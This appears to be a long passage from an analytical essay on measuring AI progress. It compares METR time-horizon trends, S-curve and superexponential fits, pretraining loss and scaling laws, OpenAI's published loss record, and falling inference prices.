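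The time horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and describes the task suite as nearly saturated. At the bottom of that range, the gain over Opus 4.5 would be only 25 minutes. At 80% reliability, the increase with Opus 4.6 was about 40% as large as all earlier increases combined.

Better measurements wouldn't remove the difficulty, because any exponential has it. Each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it. On METR's older suite, the horizon rose from 114 minutes for Claude Opus 4.1 to 289 minutes for Opus 4.5, so that increase was also larger than all the earlier growth combined.

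On a logarithmic scale, the step from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 is 1.3 doublings, compared with about 14 doublings from a one-second horizon to Opus 4.5. That is a large step for two and a half months, but much smaller than all earlier progress. A logarithmic scale also makes more sense for comparing people. The maintainers of METR's software were up to 18 times as fast as the contractors, mostly because they already knew the code, but few managers would call them 18 times as capable.

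Defenders of measuring ability in minutes can reply that intuitions about size are unreliable. People hear loudness on a roughly logarithmic scale, so a sound with ten times the power doesn't seem ten times as loud, and they may perceive ability the same way. This is possible, but it weakens one of the main attractions of time horizons, that anyone can understand them.

The time horizon is also an indirect measure of economic value. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. An employer would still have to pay for a thousand hours of work, and a model with a one-hour horizon could do much of it. A longer horizon adds value in jobs that can't be split into short, independent pieces, and the horizon doesn't measure how much of the economy's work is like that.

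The logarithm of the time horizon is better for comparing how much models have improved, although its steps are not exactly equal either. Deciding how long a job to give a model requires a figure in hours. Both scales give the same date for a milestone if the trend continues. At seven months per doubling, Kwa and colleagues expected models to reach a working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. A working month is about two doublings from the 40-hour horizon reported in November 2026, and at 3.6 months each, these would take until about the middle of 2027. That increase would be more than three times all previous progress in hours, but only about as large as the step from one hour to four in doublings.

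## Do the data show that time horizons are growing exponentially?

A projection of a working-month horizon by mid-2027 assumes that the horizon will keep doubling at a constant rate. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) disputes that assumption using METR's own data. It fits an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models and puts the inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, at 6 June 2025. METR had also fitted an S-curve, but its inflection point was far in the future.

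### Minutes or logarithms

Researchers usually fit a trend by least squares, choosing the curve that minimizes the sum of the squared errors. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to the horizon itself. This difference probably explains most of the disagreement, because the two choices weight the same models very differently.

Suppose a curve gives time horizons of 3 minutes for GPT-4 and 143 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025. On METR's original task suite, their horizons were 5.4 and 173 minutes.

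| Model | Measured horizon | Value on the curve | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.4 min | 3 min | 5.8 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 min | 143 min | 900 | 0.04 |

The curve is off by a factor of 1.8 for GPT-4 and 1.2 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The GPT-4 error therefore counts about ten times as much as the other when errors are measured in logarithms, but the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max error counts about 150 times as much when they are measured in minutes.

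A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the models with the longest horizons. Only four of the 15 models, all released between April and November 2025, had horizons above an hour. Those horizons rose fairly steadily in minutes, from 94 to 109, 138 and 173, and the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight, so the S-curve followed them closely. Its typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two errors aren't strictly comparable, since METR chose its curve to minimise a different error.

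The S-curve's 5-minute error is too small for data this uncertain. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 81 to 411 minutes, so a curve that comes within a few minutes of the estimate is partly fitting noise. The uncertainty is roughly proportional to the horizon, about a factor of two either way for weak and strong models alike, and taking logarithms makes proportional errors equal in size. The logarithmic fit is therefore the better choice for these data, whatever the true trend is.

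Later models exceeded the ceiling implied by the simple S-curve. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the bend, which fell in early June 2025, when the horizon was around 105 minutes. That implies a ceiling of about three and a half hours. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at nearly five hours in December 2025, before the S-curve paper came out. In February 2026 it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's at about 12 hours, with the lower end of the interval at 5.3 hours. The horizon of a working week reported in November is more than ten times the implied ceiling.

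### One technology after another

Ge and colleagues offered the simple curve as evidence that exponential forecasts are fragile, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. Their main argument rests on a model with two parts, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. Leaving out the constants, it is

horizon = base × (1 + reasoning)

Each part follows its own S-curve, and the reasoning part applies only to models that developers have trained to reason. In the fit, the base part bends on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning part on 6 June 2026. The projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then falls below it.

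A series of technologies that each level off can look like one exponential when their effects multiply. Ge and colleagues prove a simplified version of this. If three technologies each multiply the horizon by 2.7 a year until they level off, together they multiply it 20-fold a year at first, 7.4-fold after one levels off, and 2.7-fold after two do. Once all three have levelled off, the horizon hardly grows. Growth therefore slows each time a technology levels off, unless a new one is added. On this account, reasoning was added in late 2024, just as the gains from larger models and more data were running out.

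So far the predicted slowdown hasn't come. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 173 minutes. Doubling that about every seven months gives roughly 8 hours for September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out, and the two-part model implies somewhat less. Astra's reported horizon is about 40 hours. METR measured it on a new task suite, and Faisal says the suite's human completion times are mostly estimates. But GPT-5's horizon moved by 55% when METR last changed its suite, and a similar change would explain only a small part of a fivefold gap.

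An advocate of the two-part model could refit it with a later bend, or argue that a third technology has arrived. Ge and colleagues say that their forecast depends on whether there will be another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and that only knowledge of the field can help answer that. It can't be determined from the data, because a trend made of several S-curves looks exponential as long as new ones keep arriving.

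### Trends that agree about the past

A few weeks after the S-curve paper, the statistical debate turned to whether growth might be faster than exponential. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed METR's results with a Bayesian model, which starts from broad assumptions and uses the data to narrow them to a range of plausible values. METR estimates each model's horizon, then draws a line through the estimates. Moss instead estimated the models' abilities, the tasks' difficulties and the trend over time together, and let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

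Moss tried four shapes for the growth of ability. As before, linear growth in ability means exponential growth in minutes. All four shapes predicted the results about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. The table shows when each one reaches a horizon of 125 years, a threshold Moss takes from the AI Futures Project's forecasts of automated coding.

| Shape of the ability trend | Growth of the horizon | 125 years at 50% success | 95% range |
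|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | exponential | July 2032 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
| Quadratic | superexponential | December 2029 | July 2028 – March 2032 |
| Power law | superexponential, as fitted | June 2030 | December 2028 – January 2033 |
| Saturating | levels off | almost never | – |

The power law allowed growth either slower or faster than exponential, and the fitted curve bent upwards, so Moss found no support for slower growth within that family. But the saturating curve, which caps ability rather than the time horizon, fitted about as well as the others. Moss also tried a trend that reaches infinity on a definite date, but the data barely moved the estimate of that date from the starting assumptions.

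Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's original study, replied that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019. He guessed that a straight line and a slightly upward-bending power law would fit the whole period best. Moss refitted the four shapes to all the data and still couldn't tell which fit best. The full data have a visible kink around the arrival of reasoning models, and no single smooth curve fits it well.

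The later horizons don't settle the question either. Moss's straight line implies a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% range of 3.7 to 5.1. Extending it from Opus 4.5's five-hour horizon in November 2025 gives about 24 hours for September 2026. GPT-6 Astra's reported 40 hours is higher, as expected if growth were superexponential, but the difference is smaller than the usual uncertainty in a single horizon.

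One argument for superexponential growth doesn't rely on curve fitting. An AI that could do everything people can do would have no longest task, so its horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth can't reach infinity in finite time, so the doubling time would have to shrink at some point before then. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026), Kwa calls this a good argument but says there is little data on how fast the doubling time will shrink. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing that one assumption moves the predicted arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

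Cotra, who works at METR, gives a more concrete reason to expect a change. One person has to debug a failing test from start to finish, but a team can divide a month-long software project, and almost always divides a project that takes years of work. If every long project could be split into tasks lasting a few weeks, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size, with some copies managing others. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. But it might work for many software projects, and the time horizon would no longer be a useful measure for those.

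### How long is an 80% horizon?

An employer who wants dependable work will care more about the 80% horizon than the 50% one. Moss argued that METR's 80% estimates were about ten times too long.

The argument depends on whether 80% refers to the chance of success on a task of middling difficulty or to the average over all tasks of the same length. Take three tasks that are equally long for people but differ in difficulty for a model, so that its chances of success are 99%, 80% and 17%. The model has an 80% chance on the middle task but only a 65% chance on a task picked at random, because the hard task lowers the average more than the easy one raises it. Raising the average to 80% would require tasks about a quarter as long, if halving the length doubles the odds of success. At 50%, the easy and hard tasks cancel out, so the two definitions agree.

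Moss calls the middle-task figure "typical" and the random-task figure "marginal", and argues that users need the marginal one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss's 80% horizons were 21 minutes (typical) and 0.8 minutes (marginal), while METR's was about 15 minutes. Moss initially described METR's method as measuring the typical horizon.

Kwa disagreed, and Moss withdrew that description. METR's curve includes every attempt at every task of a given length, so differences in difficulty among those tasks already make the curve shallower and the 80% horizon shorter. For Opus 4.5, METR's figure of 42 minutes lies between Moss's typical horizon of about 110 minutes and marginal horizon of about 5 minutes.

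Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar Bayesian model. Barry agreed that the marginal definition is right, but got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. Barry guessed that Moss's analysis included tasks whose human completion times were only estimated. If someone estimates that a four-hour task takes one hour, the task will look unusually hard for its length. Such errors increase the apparent spread in difficulty, which shortens the marginal horizon.

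Barry's explanation is convincing enough that Moss's tenfold correction is probably too large. METR's figure remains doubtful, though, because careful analyses of the same model differ by more than a factor of ten, and Moss concedes that the answer at 80% depends largely on starting assumptions. The dispute matters less for the trend, since moving from the typical to the marginal definition delays the 125-year dates by 10 to 20 months but hardly changes the growth rate.

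METR's 80% horizon also isn't a separate measurement. METR calculates it from the 50% horizon *h* and the slope α of the fitted curve:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/α)

If α is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and if α is 0.6, it is about a tenth. Improving on the hardest tasks can flatten a model's curve and so lower its 80% horizon, even if the model does no worse on easier tasks.

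Time horizons can't yet be measured at higher reliability. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks at each length. The tasks would also need to be almost free of faults, because if 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

### A flat stretch in the middle

The disputes so far rest on the assumption that task difficulty rises steadily with the time humans need. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve that could rise at varying rates but never fall. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and the curve was close to straight elsewhere.

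To check that they hadn't just fitted noise, they hid about a fifth of the task families at a time and predicted the hidden results. Their two models did better than METR's type of curve on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the new estimates for some of those horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AI models, the methods gave nearly the same results.

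If the flat stretch is real, the time horizon of a model whose ability rises steadily will grow quickly from 2 minutes to 30, because tasks across that range are about equally hard for it. The horizon will then grow more slowly, even though the model's ability is still rising at the same rate. A change in the doubling time therefore doesn't always mean that the pace of improvement has changed.

METR's plot nonetheless shows a steady trend, since Nguyen and Fithian's rescaled ability scores almost reproduce it. The flat stretch affects only some of the tasks, while a model's ability score depends on all of them, so METR's straight-line method estimates ability fairly accurately even where it gets the minutes wrong. On this reading, the plot mainly tracks ability, which has risen in a nearly straight line, and the minutes on the axis are approximate labels.

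Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential trend so far, but they question whether it will continue, because difficulty need not keep rising with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans beyond 30 hours. If week-long and month-long tasks were about equally hard for AI, a small improvement could make the horizon jump from a week to a month. If month-long tasks were much harder, the horizon could stall even while ability kept rising at its usual rate.

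### Where the suite runs out

METR's data are weakest for the newest models, which matter most for judging the shape of the trend. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in its January 2026 suite.

METR (2026) reported that enlarging its task suite lowered the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval from 4.4 times the model's estimated horizon to 2.3 times. Repeating the same tasks reduces the uncertainty much less. If a model's attempts at a task were independent, as METR's basic statistical model assumes, they would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found that this happened 83% of the time, so eight attempts at one task contain little more information than one or two.

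Opus 4.6 is near the limit of what METR's task suite can measure. According to Cotra, it solved 14 of 19 software engineering tasks at least some of the time, and four of them reliably, though all 19 were estimated to take more than eight hours. The upper end of the interval for its time horizon, 66 hours, is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite, so it comes from extending the fitted curve to lengths where METR has no data.

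In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026), Barry showed how much the Opus 4.6 estimate depends on modelling details. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that should be trivial, and these failures make the fitted curve shallower. When Barry changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, the curve became steeper and crossed 50% sooner. The 50% horizon therefore fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better than the real ones. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

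A handful of tasks also had a large effect on Opus 4.6's horizon. About 15% of the suite is public, and without the public tasks the horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. For other models, leaving out the public tasks usually changes the 50% horizon by 5–10%. Four machine-learning tasks account for most of Opus 4.6's drop. Opus 4.5 succeeded on them 0% to 50% of the time, and Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry suspects that the drop is mainly noise from the suite being small.

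Errors in the human times have a more systematic effect. Barry found that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's likely true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Tasks with the longest labels are therefore more likely to have been overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Barry's rough correction lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to about seven and a half hours, though Barry stresses that the size of the correction is very uncertain.

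Most of the reasonable alternatives Barry tried shortened the newest models' 50% horizons, though generally to values within METR's intervals. METR had also just corrected its own mistake, a penalty term that made the fitted curves slightly too shallow, and the correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The warning about horizons above 16 hours dates from May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

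The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November don't fix this, and the reported working-week horizon relies more on estimates of how long tasks take people than GPT-5's two-hour horizon did.

### What happens to the doubling time

Most of these problems affect the level of the horizons much more than their rate of growth. According to a comment under shash42's *how to game the metr plot* (2025), many success curves besides METR's logistic fit the results reasonably well and still give an exponential trend.

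The November 2026 reanalysis by ErnestScribbler found that errors in estimates of how long humans take to complete the tasks can change the horizons by a factor of about two, but change the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons' confidence intervals widened by 14% when the reanalysis accounted for failed attempts, tasks that nobody completed and the small number of people who attempted each task.

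Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. If one engineer finishes a task in three hours and another gives up after six, METR uses only the three hours, although the second attempt suggests that the task often takes longer. Kwa defends leaving the failures out, arguing that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. This adjustment lengthens the horizons and Barry's correction for overestimated tasks shortens them, so it isn't clear whether METR's horizons are too long or too short overall.

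A twofold error in the lengths of the longest tasks would have little effect on the doubling time over the whole record, because the horizon has grown so much. If METR has labelled those tasks as twice as long as they really are, but labelled shorter tasks correctly, one of the measured doublings is false. The horizon doubled about 14 times between one second and Opus 4.5's five hours, so removing one doubling lengthens the average doubling time by about 8%. The error matters more over shorter periods. There were about 6.5 doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, and removing one lengthens the doubling time by 18%. There were only 1.4 doublings between o3, from April 2025, and Opus 4.5, seven months later, and removing one would make the doubling time about three and a half times as long.

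Kwa credits a METR colleague, Tom Cunningham, with the warning that errors in the lengths of the longest tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. The long-run rate, one doubling every six to seven months from 2019 to 2025, is much more reliable than a doubling time calculated from a single year's models.

The one bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test might change even the long-run growth rate. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, the time labels on long tasks are too short, and horizons are doubling faster than METR's trend suggests. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

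## What happens when progress is plotted against computing power instead of time?

The charts so far plot progress against time, but models improve because developers use more computing power, or compute, and find better ways of using it. Researchers who study training therefore often plot results against compute. They usually measure those results by training loss, which requires neither exam questions nor timed human experts.

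### Guessing the next token

Language models are first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a vast collection of text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After "I really like", the model's loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate", which is 2.3 if the probability was 10% and 0.11 if it was 90%. Training loss is the average over all the tokens in a text, so a lower loss means better predictions. Despite the name, researchers usually report it for text kept out of training, because a model can memorise text it has seen.

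Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*, reports a loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4 on OpenAI's own test text. That is a perplexity of about 2.5, so on average GPT-4 was as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely ones.

Loss also has a meaning outside any test, because prediction and compression are equivalent. A compression program built on a model with half the loss could store the same text in half the space. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes pretraining as training a compressor on a very large body of text. Loss is therefore a ratio scale for compression, but that doesn't make it one for ability.

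No model can reach a loss of zero on ordinary text, because some of it is unpredictable. Even a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0.69 per toss on a list of coin tosses, and it couldn't be certain which of several possible names a programmer would give a variable. Researchers call the lowest possible loss the irreducible loss and everything above it the reducible loss. The exact value of the irreducible loss is unknown.

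### A millionfold increase to halve the loss

Scaling laws describe how loss falls as compute grows. In the simplest version, the reducible loss is a power of compute:

reducible loss = A × C^(−α)

The reducible loss follows the formula *A* × *C*^(−α), where *C* is the compute used in training, *A* is a constant, and the exponent α sets how quickly the loss falls. If α is 0.05, which is close to early published estimates, doubling the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, a fall of 3.4%. Halving the reducible loss takes 20 doublings, or about a million times as much compute.

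| Compute | Reducible loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | – |
| 10 | 0.891 | 0.109 |
| 100 | 0.794 | 0.097 |
| 1,000 | 0.708 | 0.086 |
| 10,000 | 0.631 | 0.077 |
| 100,000 | 0.562 | 0.069 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.501 | 0.061 |

On ordinary axes, these figures drop steeply and then form a long, nearly flat tail. The first 9 extra units of compute lower the loss by 0.109, while the last 900,000 lower it by only 0.061. On logarithmic axes, the same figures form a straight line, because each tenfold increase in compute removes 11% of the remaining reducible loss.

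When progress is plotted against time, the shape of the curve depends on how fast compute grows. If compute grows fourfold a year, the reducible loss falls by 6.7% a year and halves in ten years. Starting from a reducible loss of 1, it falls by 0.067 in the first year, 0.063 in the second and 0.058 in the third, which looks like steady progress.

"Scaling is hitting a wall" and "scaling works as predicted" are both fair descriptions of the table. Someone who pays for the compute sees that each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and achieves slightly less. A researcher who extrapolates the straight line from the first three rows predicts the last row exactly. They agree on every number but disagree about whether the last 0.061 is worth 900,000 units of compute, which depends on what the model can do afterwards.

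A real departure from the law would appear as points above the straight line. But the line is straight only after researchers subtract the floor, which they have to estimate from the same data. If they set the floor too low, the line flattens and progress seems to stall, and if they set it too high, the line bends downwards and progress seems to speed up.

### Small falls in loss, large changes in ability

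Loss is an average per token, so the effect of a small drop builds up over a long text. When loss falls from 0.91 to 0.80, the probability that a model assigns to a passage of 100 tokens rises by a factor of e^11, or about 60,000.

Most tokens are also easy, and a few matter far more than the rest. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 tokens in a program decide whether it works, and a new model raises its chance of getting each of them right from 10% to 90%. The loss falls by only 0.022, but if the ten tokens are independent, the chance of getting them all right rises from one in ten billion to 35%.

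The same fall of 0.022 could also come without any useful gain in capability. If 50 of the 1,000 tokens are spaces and line breaks, the new model could lower the loss this much just by learning the company's layout habits and raising the probability it assigns to each of those tokens from 64% to 99%. Weights & Biases, which sells software for tracking training runs, argues that small improvements in loss can bring disproportionately large changes in behaviour because a model that compresses better also generalises better. That is probably true on average, but the change in behaviour depends on which tokens the model has become better at predicting.

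Loss is therefore precise but hard to interpret. Pachocki links GPT-4's loss to the first productive step-by-step reasoning, and losses below 0.8 to the "emergence of transformative capabilities in fields like cybersecurity and mathematics". These links were made only after the capabilities had appeared. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. The loss threshold that Du and colleagues found for abilities has the same weakness, since a developer learns where it is only by crossing it.

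Pretraining loss also leaves out the next stage of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a reasoning model. Their losses were about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, respectively. At 5 index points per doubling of the time horizon, that 22-point gap is more than four doublings.

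In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress doesn't show up in loss. The study used 19 downloadable reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov predicted each model's score on Epoch's index from its loss before reinforcement learning and its release date. Among models with the same loss, one released a year later scored 6.9 points higher on average. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that progress (95% interval 35% to 75%) would have happened without any fall in loss. Ivanov doubts how far the result applies to the leading companies' private models.

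A very capable model can still have a very high loss. Ivanov's example is a model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite on any text that contains a Z, however good it is at everything else.

### Counting better methods as extra compute

Better algorithms and data also let developers reach a given loss with less compute. Researchers include these gains in the horizontal axis by plotting effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by how many times more compute an older method would have needed for the same loss. If a 2026 method reaches a certain loss with a tenth of the compute that a 2023 method needed, each unit of compute used with the 2026 method counts as ten.

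This assumes that the multiplier is the same for small and large training runs. Suppose two methods give the same reducible loss at one unit of compute, but the newer one has an exponent of 0.055 instead of 0.05. Its multiplier at C units of compute is then C^0.1, which is about 2 at a thousand units and 4 at a million. Developers usually test new methods in small runs, which would understate the benefit in this case. If the newer method had a smaller exponent than the older one, small runs would overstate it.

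Effective compute also assumes that separate improvements multiply. Two methods that each halve the compute needed might remove the same waste, and using both would then save little more than using one. The multiplier depends on the test text too. A training mix with more computer code will look very efficient on code and perhaps inefficient on poetry, so one model can have several values of effective compute.

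Testing the scaling law becomes circular if researchers work out the multiplier from a model's loss, because that model will then land on the curve whatever its loss is. The law is testable only if they measure the multiplier in separate, smaller runs and then use it to predict the loss of the large one.

### OpenAI publishes its record

Companies rarely publish their models' losses, so outsiders have mostly had to guess them. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki released figures for 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. All the figures come from one fixed set of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. Pachocki proposed using the measure to set shared safety limits.

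*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR's analysis of the release, fits two connected straight lines to loss against release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out an unreleased internal model that OpenAI also put on its chart.

Standard scaling laws suggest that progress slows gradually. When effective compute grows by the same percentage each year, the loss falls each year by a constant share of what is left to remove, so each fall should be slightly smaller than the last.

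Inverting the scaling law also gives the effective compute each rate would require. This example assumes a loss of 0.9, roughly where OpenAI's models were before the break, and an exponent of 0.05.

| Assumed floor | Yearly growth in effective compute at the old rate | Yearly growth at the new rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6-fold | 45-fold |
| 0.3 | 2.1-fold | about 410-fold |
| 0.6 | 4.6-fold | about 2.4 million-fold |

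The old rate implies ordinary growth in computing power wherever the floor is, but the new rate implies growth that no company could sustain by buying chips. An exponent of 0.1 would shrink the figures in the last column to about 7-fold, 20-fold and 1,500-fold, so the amount of growth to be explained depends on numbers that OpenAI hasn't published. Still, larger runs of the old kind are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

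### Catching up, or speeding up?

One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up after a delay. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says it is common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described Spud, the code name for a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its training problems, applied two years of accumulated improvements, and then took advantage of computing capacity it had been unable to use. The post calls this the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out.

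This is plausible. If available compute grew fourfold and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, two missed years would amount to a 144-fold increase in effective compute (16 × 9), all arriving within months. That is within the range of the table's smaller figures.

Anthropic's loss curve, which its chief science officer Jared Kaplan published on 4 December, gives some support to the catch-up account. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, says that METR then updated its analysis. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. A company that didn't stall would have less to catch up on. Still, a speed-up at both companies suggests that OpenAI's backlog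 isn't the only cause.

Some of the bend may come from how loss is measured. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a different tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) from GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for the change. If the newer tokenizer cuts the same code into 3% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and an equally good model's loss rises from 0.91 to 0.94. That would hide more than a year of progress at the old rate. Spreading this hidden progress over the roughly three years before the break would raise the old rate to about 0.03 a year and cut METR's ratio from seven to about five.

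Techkoll reports that METR puts the speed-up at between four and ten times, depending on how it fits the trend. The ratio is this sensitive because its denominator is so small. The steep line is also based on less than ten months of releases.

The test text is another concern. Toby Ord, who proposed the half-life model of time horizons, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Critics have pointed out that developers now train models on more code, which would lower the loss on code faster than on other text. Ivanov's results count against this, because the losses of the 19 downloadable models on web text, code and miscellaneous text were closely correlated, and switching between these kinds of text hardly changed the estimate. But those models came from many companies, and OpenAI's training mix could have shifted more than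 theirs.

The trend also depends on which models are plotted. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025, had a similar loss to GPT-5.5, which came out more than a year later. OpenAI could therefore reach that level well before the break. A line through only the record-setting models would have dropped in early 2025 and then stayed level for about a year.

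Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. That would show whether OpenAI's newer models lie further along the old scaling curve because they used more compute, or below it because OpenAI's methods improved. The two look the same when the axis shows dates. The flat stretch from 2023 to 2025 is also poor evidence that scaling had stopped working, because a company that trains base models of similar size for three years will have a flat curve even if the scaling law holds.

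### A bend in the loss but not in the index

OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2 Pro scores 29 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index. From GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-6 Astra, the loss fell quickly, but the index rose by 11 points in about nine months, close to its usual pace of 14 points a year. METR's index shows no break in early 2026 either.

In a research note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, such as those a reasoning model uses to work through a problem. Using these tokens better raises benchmark scores even when the loss barely changes, and both indices let models use output tokens flexibly. OpenAI's models could have improved mainly in their use of tokens until 2025 and mainly in their loss since then.

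For the index to stay straight, though, the gains from using tokens must have shrunk just as the gains from lower loss grew. That would be a coincidence if the two were unrelated, but less surprising if OpenAI moved researchers and compute from one to the other. Kaplan's account of Anthropic fits the general idea, since large-scale reinforcement learning there greatly raised scores on Epoch's index but hardly changed the loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

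The explanations for the bend lead to different forecasts. If OpenAI was mostly catching up, its loss should fall more slowly once the backlog runs out, perhaps during 2027. According to Lorica, Pachocki expects that AI could instead help discover a burst of pretraining advances as early as that year. The steep line would then continue or steepen, and the loss would move even further from standard scaling-law predictions.

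## Is progress still exponential when cost is counted?

Developers pay to train a model once, but inference, the computing that produces each answer, costs money every time someone uses the model. Letting a model work longer on each problem often raises its score, so a chart of record scores may partly reflect how much money evaluators spent. Cost-normalised metrics remove this effect by dividing performance by money or compute, or by holding either performance or resources fixed and tracking the other.

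One metric that counts cost is the lowest price of reaching a fixed score, such as 75% on a science exam. This price can keep halving without ever reaching zero, so it tends to fall exponentially.

Another way to count cost is to track the best score for a fixed budget. That score can follow an S-curve, a straight line or an exponential depending on the scale used, as the scores of the five invented models did.

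An employer may care more about the ratio of an AI's cost to a person's wages for the same task. For any particular task, this ratio falls as the price of reaching a fixed score falls. For the longest task the newest model can do, the ratio may hold steady or rise, because that task gets longer every year.

### How fast the price of a fixed score falls

AI companies usually charge by the token. In 2025, Epoch AI used these prices to find the cheapest models that could match past records on six benchmarks. The price of matching a record fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 53% at $0.12 per million tokens, about 300 times less.

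Some of the fastest price declines were measured over short periods. The price of matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond fell 33-fold in less than eight months, from $6.00 to $0.18. Epoch AI's fitted line gives a rate of 400-fold a year, though the data cover less than a year.

These estimates leave out reasoning models, which write many more tokens per answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) includes them by multiplying the number of tokens each model used on a whole benchmark by the price per token. From April 2024 to late 2025, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. It fell 31-fold a year among models with the highest GPQA Diamond scores, but only 1.7-fold among those with the lowest. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, the data were so sparse that the price may not have fallen at all.

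*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a September report for Epoch AI, gives the latest large estimate. It found that the price of a given level of performance fell 13-fold a year, or 47% a quarter, across five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year on maths problems and 7- to 10-fold on game-based puzzles. For example, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for about 0.04 cents.

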